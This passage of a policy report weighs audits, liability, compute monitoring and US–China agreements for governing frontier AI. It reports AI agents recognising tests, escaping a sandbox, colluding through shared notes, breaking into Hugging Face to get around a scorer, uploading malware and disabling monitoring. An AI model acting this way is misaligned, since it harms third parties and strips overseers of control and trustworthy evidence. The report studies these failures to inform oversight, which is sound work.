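They propose a single non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American accounting board that Congress created after Enron. It would write standards for the government to approve, repeat some audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. Most of its leaders should probably come from outside both the AI and the auditing industries, to reduce the risk that either would capture it. The accounting board has shown that such checks are worthwhile. In 2023 it found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it inspected, although it deliberately selects riskier ones.

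Such supervision costs money. An earlier version of AB 1405, which only set up a system for enrolling auditors and reporting misconduct, would have cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). A body that repeated audits would need more money and would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

### Too few auditors and no settled standard

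Even a well-designed audit system would be short of qualified auditors. An auditor may need to understand machine learning, computer security and biology, and many people with this knowledge work for frontier developers or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, while former employees could help with narrow technical tasks. They also want to train academic researchers. Developers will hire bad auditors if governments require audits faster than good auditors become available.

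Auditors also lack detailed criteria for judging a frontier model. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, has published a first standard, but it covers the conditions of an evaluation, such as independence and access, not how safe a model must be. Two competent auditors could therefore study the same evidence and disagree about whether the model should pass. But strict criteria written too early may lead developers to train their models to pass the tests without making them safer.

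### Models that recognise a test

In a 2025 experiment with about 1,000 conversations and tasks, Joe Needham and others found that the best AI models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people. Later that year Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses sometimes included a suspicion that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests.

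This could make an audit much less informative. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1% of realistic situations. If it never recognises a test, an auditor who runs 300 independent tests has a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. If it recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in all of those, the rate that the auditor can observe falls to 0.1%, and the chance becomes

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%.

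The auditor would now need about 3,000 tests to get back to 95%. If the model detected every test of a certain kind, running more tests of that kind would not help.

To guard against a model behaving differently when tested, auditors can make tests look more like ordinary work, examine the model's internal activity, and check records of how it behaved with real users. All of these methods need more access than an AAL-1 audit provides. An audit of the company's procedures is less vulnerable to this problem because it checks facts the model can't change, such as the date a committee approved its release.

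### What happens after a bad report?

A good audit makes a violation more likely to come to light. In the example in the first section, a developer could gain $200 million by skipping safety tests and risked a $1 billion fine. The chances of detection, attribution and action were 50%, 60% and 50%, so the expected penalty was only $150 million. If an audit raises the chance of detection to 90%, the expected penalty becomes

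0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × $1 billion = $270 million,

and the developer runs the tests. With a maximum fine of $1 million, as for a first violation in Illinois, even certain punishment would cost the developer only 0.5% of what it gained. And if the report goes only to the developer's board, a regulator may never have the chance to act.

The auditors in Gujarat had a regulator behind them that could close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off, but catching more violations was not always enough. In another experiment over roughly the same period, the same economists and the regulator doubled the inspection rate at a random group of plants, and compliance improved only slightly. The extra inspections found mostly moderate violations, while the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for extreme ones. AI auditors will also need the backing of an authority that is willing to punish ordinary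 violations. Of the systems compared here, only the EU's sends audit findings to an authority that can impose a fine large enough to worry a frontier developer.

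## Would these tools have prevented the AI break-ins of 2026?

In July 2026, during a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack, hundreds of AI agents got out of the test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. (An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser.) Nobody had told them to, and an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to sell did most of the work. OpenAI and the evaluator METR each published a long account on 26 August, which makes this the best case for checking what the tools described so far would have changed.

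### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. It had switched off some of the safeguards that customers' models have, to learn what the models could do without them. The test, called ExploitGym, asks agents to exploit flaws in software, and some of its tasks may be impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, the 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved. When agents began leaving one another messages without permission, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198.

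The messages had started earlier, in training. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking for it in a storage system that all the agents shared. Others found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and around then an OpenAI team saw that an agent was using the message board and that agents were getting online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call team advised that they did not need to stop the run.

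On 4 July the agents' heavy use brought the storage system down. The next day staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, closed the gaps they had found and let the hacking tests resume on 7 July. The agents were online again on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they took Hugging Face's credentials, gained control of parts of its servers and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets apparently linked to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

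Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI wrote to it the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI's staff began investigating their own agents after another alert on 19 July, and on the 20th they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. The companies compared evidence and found it matched. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July. The California Attorney General says that, by OpenAI's own account, it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. The technical report puts OpenAI's alert first, but in both versions Hugging Face knew about the break-in before OpenAI did.

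OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI also says that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but staff had already received an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the test continue.

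### What METR could and couldn't examine

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the attack. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

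OpenAI says the agents were looking for the test's solutions. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers but expected the scorer to reject any answer obtained by cheating. As far as METR could tell, they attacked another company to get around a check that OpenAI had never set up. Legislators could hardly have predicted this, and any list of forbidden behaviour will leave something out. This suggests that rules should require developers to contain and monitor their agents.

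OpenAI chose what METR could investigate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for a review of only 7 to 13 July. METR says the agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts it read were from 7 July or later. The earlier episodes in training, OpenAI's handling of the incident and its planned repairs were out of scope. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR says any omission important to its conclusions is noted. METR admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting choices.

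The best outside account doesn't explain why staff let the test continue after 27 June, which is what a court or regulator would most want to know. METR has since called for investigations that go further. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says they should establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. The investigations could take months.

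### The other incidents

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, in some cases as early as April. One model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 real computers, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, la California fa causa*.

On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later. The 15-day reporting rule in California's law covers a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could plausibly argue that the law did not require it to report either the Medicare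 incident or the July one.

OpenAI and other developers often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. OpenAI reported more than 80 losses of control to California and had made 27 of them public by the time the state sued. Many of the 80 may have been minor, and IBTimes UK cautions that the figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. But outsiders can't tell how many were minor because, according to California, OpenAI refused to give details of them all.

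In all these cases, the harm or risk came from training or testing, not from a product someone had bought. Internal use carries a similar risk. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A law that takes effect when a model goes on sale comes too late to prevent harm during training, testing or internal use.

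### The July case under each tool

The entries in this table are reasoned judgements, since nobody can rerun July under different rules.

| Tool | Would it have required a precaution beforehand? | Would it have detected the break-in? | Would it have imposed a cost afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | Hardly, because the main model was never for sale | No | Possibly, if EU law reaches models still in testing |
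| Export controls | No | No | Only through an improvised order like the one against Fable |
| Compute monitoring | Only with a limit low enough to block some commercial models too | No | No, unless the developer had broken a compute rule |
| Liability | No, though the threat of damages was a reason to take care | No | Probably, but after years in court |
| Audit | Yes, if evaluators were on site and could delay a test | Probably, from the earlier alerts | Only if a regulator, insurer or customer acted on the report |

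Market access is a slightly stronger tool here than it first appears, because GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part in the attack. The AI Act's security and reporting duties cover such a model. But the version in the test ran inside OpenAI with reduced safeguards, and the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August, three weeks after the break-in. The Commission's later requests for information may lead to a penalty.

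The Commerce Department used export law against the wrong model. When it acted against Fable on 12 June, OpenAI's agents had been getting online from inside OpenAI's systems for more than two weeks. The department would not have learned about them through export law. If it had known, it could have barred OpenAI's foreign employees from the experimental model, but that would not have stopped the agents.

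Compute monitoring would have shown a large American company using its chips for ordinary work in the expected place. A limit on training could have kept the main model from being built, but it would have had to block GPT-5.6 Sol as well, because OpenAI describes the two models as comparable in scale. If someone had known about the attack, an off-switch in the chips could have ended it within minutes, but OpenAI could already stop its own tests at any time.

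Liability gave OpenAI a reason to be careful, but perhaps too weak a one. Hugging Face's chief executive said he would not sue and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and the complete records of what the agents did, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). Suppose managers had expected damages of that size if the agents attacked another company, and on 27 June had put the chance at 5%. The expected damages would have been

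0.05 × $100 million = $5 million.

If stopping the tests for two weeks cost $10 million, the on-call staff would have continued unless they thought the chance of a break-in was above 10%. But they probably made no such calculation. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand what the message board meant. To prevent the break-in, the fear of damages would have had to lead the company, months earlier, to build better monitoring and give staff a clear rule on when to stop a test.

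An audit had the best chance of preventing the break-in, but only if it was well timed. OpenAI's staff first noticed the agents' behaviour around 26 May, and the attack began 46 days later, on 11 July. An auditor who visited once a year on a random date would have had about a one in eight chance of arriving in that period. An evaluator working inside OpenAI every day could have connected the May observation with the June alert and the July crash, and objected when the tests were about to restart. The objection would have mattered only if OpenAI had been required to act on it. No law gave an outsider that power in July, and the audits that Illinois will require don't begin until 2028. Reuters reports that members of Congress have proposed requiring independent security audits for the most powerful models.

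### Lawsuits but no penalties yet

A public interest law group filed the first lawsuit over the break-in on 29 September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It asks a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California filed its own suit on 16 November. Two days later, Arizona's attorney general said her office had opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents". She did not name the other companies or the banks (Thomas, *Arizona investigating OpenAI, other firms over possible rogue agents*). The investigation may end without charges.

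By late November there was no public sign that a court or regulator had fined any company over the break-ins, or that anyone had settled. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation was still open. Four months is not long for a lawsuit, so the lack of fines or settlements doesn't show that liability has failed. But OpenAI's known losses up to then were the money it spent on repairs and lawyers, the damage to its reputation, and the work it chose to stop.

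### The companies' own pauses

The restraint that followed the break-ins came from the companies themselves. OpenAI began blocking ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the family of models behind the attack, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it found another version from the same family still running, so even a company that wants to stop may not know everything it has to switch off.

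Broader pauses followed. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside partners and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after another agent escaped, OpenAI said it would pause most other work in which its most capable models use tools. Days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

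These decisions are evidence for voluntary restraint. No law required them, they delayed valuable work, and OpenAI acted within days of finding the cause, before anyone had sued. A regulator would have needed longer just to learn which model to stop. OpenAI also admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models broke into both its own systems and Hugging Face's, which it would not have published if it had expected to hide everything.

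But OpenAI could have stopped the tests just as easily on 27 June, or kept them switched off after 5 July, and either decision would probably have prevented the break-in. It paused only after a victim had gone public. The later pauses weren't purely voluntary either, because by then the company was facing regulators, legislators and angry customers, and it's hard to know how much it would have done without that pressure.

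A company can also end its own pause whenever it likes, without showing that it has solved the problem. On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest training run, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but the run continued for another two hours. In August OpenAI had set a goal of alerting staff within 30 minutes, and said it expected them to pause the work if they could not rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. If California is right, the run continued for about twice as long as the plan allowed, and the plan carried no penalty for that.

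OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of restraint, because the company acted on a test result before any customer had the model. But OpenAI can still run the model internally, and the July break-in began with internal use. The decision therefore protects OpenAI's customers much more than it protects companies like Hugging Face.

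## Could these tools hold between the United States and China?

A company that pauses gives its competitors time to catch up, and governments worry about each other for the same reason. In November 2026, after meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's preferred term for AI. If leaders in both countries believe this, each government will let its companies race even if it would prefer that nobody did.

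### Two versions of the race

Suppose each government can either restrain its developers or let them race. Each cell in the table shows the outcome's value to the United States first and to China second, in invented points.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China restrains its developers, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States in both cases, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes developers who fear a catastrophe but race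 anyway as stuck in a collective action problem of this kind.

Now suppose the two governments agree to hold back for three years and can monitor each other well enough to discover secret racing after one year. The side that kept its word then starts racing too. The cheater gets 4 for a third of the period and 1 for the rest, which is

(1/3 × 4) + (2/3 × 1) = 2.

The other side gets 0 for the first year and 1 after that, or about 0.7 overall.

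| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 3, 3 | 0.7, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0.7 | 1, 1 |

If one side holds back, the other now does best by holding back too, since it gets 3 rather than the 2 it would get by racing. But a government that expects the other to race will still race, since it gets 1 rather than 0.7. Holding back therefore requires some trust. With these numbers, the United States should hold back if it sees more than about a one in four chance that China will too.

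Penalties can make up for slow detection. If cheating stayed hidden for 30 of the 36 months, the cheater would get 3.5 points, compared with 3 for keeping the agreement. Sanctions or a cut in chip supplies would then have to take away more than 0.5 points to make cheating the worse choice.

Both remedies become much harder if leaders think the winner takes everything. If racing alone were worth 20 points instead of 4, monitors would have to discover cheating within about four months, or the penalty would have to be enormous. But a leader who thought racing would probably end in disaster for both countries would value it so little that almost any agreement would hold.

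### What the two governments have agreed

The two governments agreed to a formal dialogue on AI governance when Trump visited Beijing in May, and China's foreign ministry confirmed this the following week (South China Morning Post, 2026). AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that before Xi's return visit in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. At the White House, Xi called for AI to stay under human control. After their talks, Trump told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead.

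Each government then published its own list of results. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a communication channel for incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has the same two items but calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, while a Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the American wording. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

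Neither list defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. In mid-November the governments still had not disclosed who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. That would be useful, because governments that test for the same things will find it easier to agree on limits.

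Governments can report through the incident channel only what they know, and OpenAI itself took about a week to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might well find out before Washington. The channel would work much better if each country required its developers to report such incidents to their own government within a day or two.

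Political quarrels could also close the channel. China suspended a military hotline in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed in November 2023 to restore it, but contacts through it remained limited, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Their militaries began new talks on crisis communication on 2 November 2026.

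The understanding reached at Shenzhen on 19 November is even less definite. Bessent announced the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he said, more narrowly, that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, The Straits Times reported. The first version might cover a drone that chooses its own target, but the second probably would not.

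No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should cooperate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but did not mention military decisions. By contrast, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments put that agreement in writing.

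*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under pressure could rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves a computer's list of targets in ten seconds is still technically involved in the decision. Both militaries also want the speed that AI offers. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Liao said the Chinese military wants to use AI to act faster than its adversaries.

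The two governments announced no way to verify these commitments and no penalty for breaking them. None of the commitments limits what a developer may train. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But he said afterwards that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as Frudd reported. The two expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

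### Chips as a bargaining offer

Each country has something the other needs. The United States and its partners control the best chips, and China controls minerals that it has already used to win concessions. So far both countries have used this leverage to bargain over trade and access to technology, and neither has publicly offered the other anything in exchange for safer AI.

Chips would be the obvious American offer, but the United States restricts them to keep its lead, and Bessent repeated in November that "we must stay ahead". Suppose Washington offered a Chinese developer 100,000 chips like Nvidia's H100 in return for proper safety tests. The developer could use them to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. It might pass every test and still overtake its American rivals. An offer of 1,000 chips would not threaten the American lead, but a large developer would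 hardly change its plans for so few.

The conflict would mostly disappear if both countries capped their largest training runs. Extra chips would then help China serve more users, but its developers could not use them to train a model above the cap. The United States could supply chips to data centres that admitted inspectors, and cut off supplies if the inspectors found a run above the cap. Offering chips therefore makes more sense as part of a limit on both countries than in exchange for a limit on China alone. Even then, China might not find the offer very attractive, since it has ordered few of the H200s it is already allowed to buy.

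Washington could also offer tariff cuts, which don't help anyone train a model. In September the two governments arranged to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. The United States could make the next round of cuts depend on inspections. If a similar round lowered tariffs by ten percentage points, Chinese exporters would gain up to $3 billion a year. But a trade dispute, for example over soybeans, could then end an agreement on AI safety.

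### How long could one country pause alone?

A government that can't get an agreement could still restrain its own companies. How long it could do so before rivals catch up depends partly on how far behind they are. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months for two Chinese models on cybersecurity tasks. Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

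If the United States stopped all frontier training for a year and Chinese developers kept their current pace, they would close a four-month lag in four months and lead for the remaining eight. This may overstate their speed, because some of them reportedly learn from the outputs of American models and would have nothing better to copy once they caught up. The lag estimates also compare only publicly available models, so they don't cover models that developers in either country haven't released.

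A short pause uses up much less of a lead. OpenAI's two-week pause in August would have used up less than an eighth of a four-month lead if it had stopped all progress, and it didn't. If a developer found that its new model could break into banks, it could hold the model back for several weeks while software companies repaired the flaws. It would be more likely to lose its place to another American company than to a Chinese one, and an American law could prevent that by making all American developers wait.

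But the lag also means an ability withheld in January may be available for anyone to download by summer. A pause in one country gives defenders a few months to prepare. To keep a dangerous ability out of circulation for longer, the agreement would have to include the developers of the best open-weight models, many of whom are Chinese.

An agreement between the United States and China alone would give more time. Scher and colleagues think the next closest country would need a couple of years to catch up, so the two governments would have to bring in the others before then.

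### Two treaty designs

Scher and colleagues want to stop progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until developers know how to build it safely. Their agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. A thousand H100 chips would reach the upper limit in about 29 days, and ten would reach the lower limit in the same time. The ban would have stopped DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

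An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, because the agreement is easier to change if few governments have to consent. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and the members would gather them in monitored data centres and track every new chip. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

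Since better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute, the agreement would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide. Interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers would help enforce the ban. Countries that joined could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that did not would face export controls on chips and chipmaking inputs, economic sanctions and visa bans. If these measures failed, members would "disrupt" dangerous development, a term that could include sabotage or even force.

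Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed agreement everyone would lose some benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might reveal secrets, and governments could abuse some of the new powers. They also accept that the political will does not exist yet, so they describe a series of smaller steps leading to the full agreement.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a less drastic "conditional" treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and decision-making. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would supervise the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty would use existing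 methods where possible and change as research improved.

The conditional treaty is easier to sign, because work continues unless the auditors find something serious. In the payoff tables, each side gives up less by keeping its word. But the treaty is also easier to argue about, because deciding what is "unacceptable" takes judgement, and tests of AI models seldom settle the question. An inspector can more readily establish that a run used more than 10²⁴ operations. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's institute as saying that its evaluations cannot certify that a system is safe.

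They also discuss the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. It may answer questions about biology without being able to help an amateur make a weapon. An American institute could therefore see a Chinese model's score as grounds for a pause while a Chinese institute saw it as harmless. One remedy, proposed by other researchers, is to require developers to supply positive evidence of safety and to wait if that evidence is inconclusive.

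Governments could combine the two designs by auditing large training runs and banning the largest. An earlier proposal by Tolga Bilge would have reserved models trained with more than 10²³ operations for a joint international laboratory and banned all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵. A higher threshold for the ban would be easier to accept but would allow more dangerous models.

### Could anyone verify China's compliance?

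The most common objection to any such treaty is that China would sign it and then train models in secret. How easily it could do so depends on the treaty's limit on training compute. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs tens of thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. But a thousand chips could do a run of 10²⁴ in a month, and that is less than 1% of the median estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024. A limit of 10²⁴, which Scher and colleagues prefer, is therefore much harder to verify than one of 10²⁶.

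A single hidden run at that scale would gain China little at first. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after four years the same run could produce a model that takes about 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train today. That is a good reason for the ban on research, but the ban is the hardest part of the plan to verify, because a few people with small computers can work on algorithms.

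The Cold War offers precedents for agreements with and without inspections. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Moscow had refused inspections on its territory for decades before that. But the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and after signing it, the Soviet Union secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. Large data centres could be monitored much as missile factories were, but research on algorithms would be easier to hide, as germ research was.

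Scher and colleagues would let the United States and China each verify compliance independently, so neither government would have to trust the other or a neutral agency. China would need this as much as the United States would. OpenAI has not given details of every case in which it lost control of its agents, so a Chinese official could reasonably ask how anyone would verify American compliance.

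### Regulators without independence

Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party, which is a bigger problem for the conditional treaty because the treaty relies on national institutes to judge the risk. A Chinese institute could hardly pause a leading model if the Party wanted it finished. Scholefield and colleagues list institutes or similar bodies in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, but none in China. The counterpart China formed in February 2025 is a network of existing research institutions with no known power to stop a developer.

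Chinese regulators can act forcefully even though they depend on the Party. In November 2020 they halted the roughly $35 billion share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. If Xi decided that limits on AI served China, officials could probably impose them on every developer in the country faster than Congress could pass a law. Other governments would need evidence that officials had imposed the limits, and inspectors can get much of it from chips and training records without relying on a Chinese regulator's opinion.

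Audits that require judgement are harder. American and Chinese evaluators could test the same model together and report separately, but companies and militaries in both countries would resist giving foreigners access to their best models. The United States doesn't have fully independent evaluators either. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business.

### American reversals

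China also has reason to doubt the United States, because American policy often changes with the president. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its terms. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office. He has two years left, and his successor could abandon any agreement he makes with Xi.

Ratification by the Senate would not guarantee that the United States stayed in an agreement. George W. Bush took the country out of a ratified treaty on missile defence in 2002, and Trump left the missile treaty that had put inspectors in Utah in 2019. But both treaties required six months' notice, and open withdrawal does less damage than secret cheating because the other government has time to restart its own programme. In the second table, a government with that time gets 1, while one that is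 cheated gets 0.7. Six months is also longer than Epoch's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. An AI agreement could require the same notice and keep inspectors in the data centres until the notice period ended.

Small steps would also limit the damage from a reversal. If the two countries began by reporting serious incidents and then exchanged test results, neither would lose much if the other stopped. A cap on training would come only after these steps had worked for some time, perhaps under more than one president.

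American policy could also shift towards restraint. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, VOA reported. If Congress put limits on American training into law, a president could not repeal them alone, and China would have a firmer commitment to respond to than a conversation in Shenzhen. Congress could make the limits lapse after a few months unless China adopted similar ones, so that the United States would not hold back alone for longer than its lead allowed.
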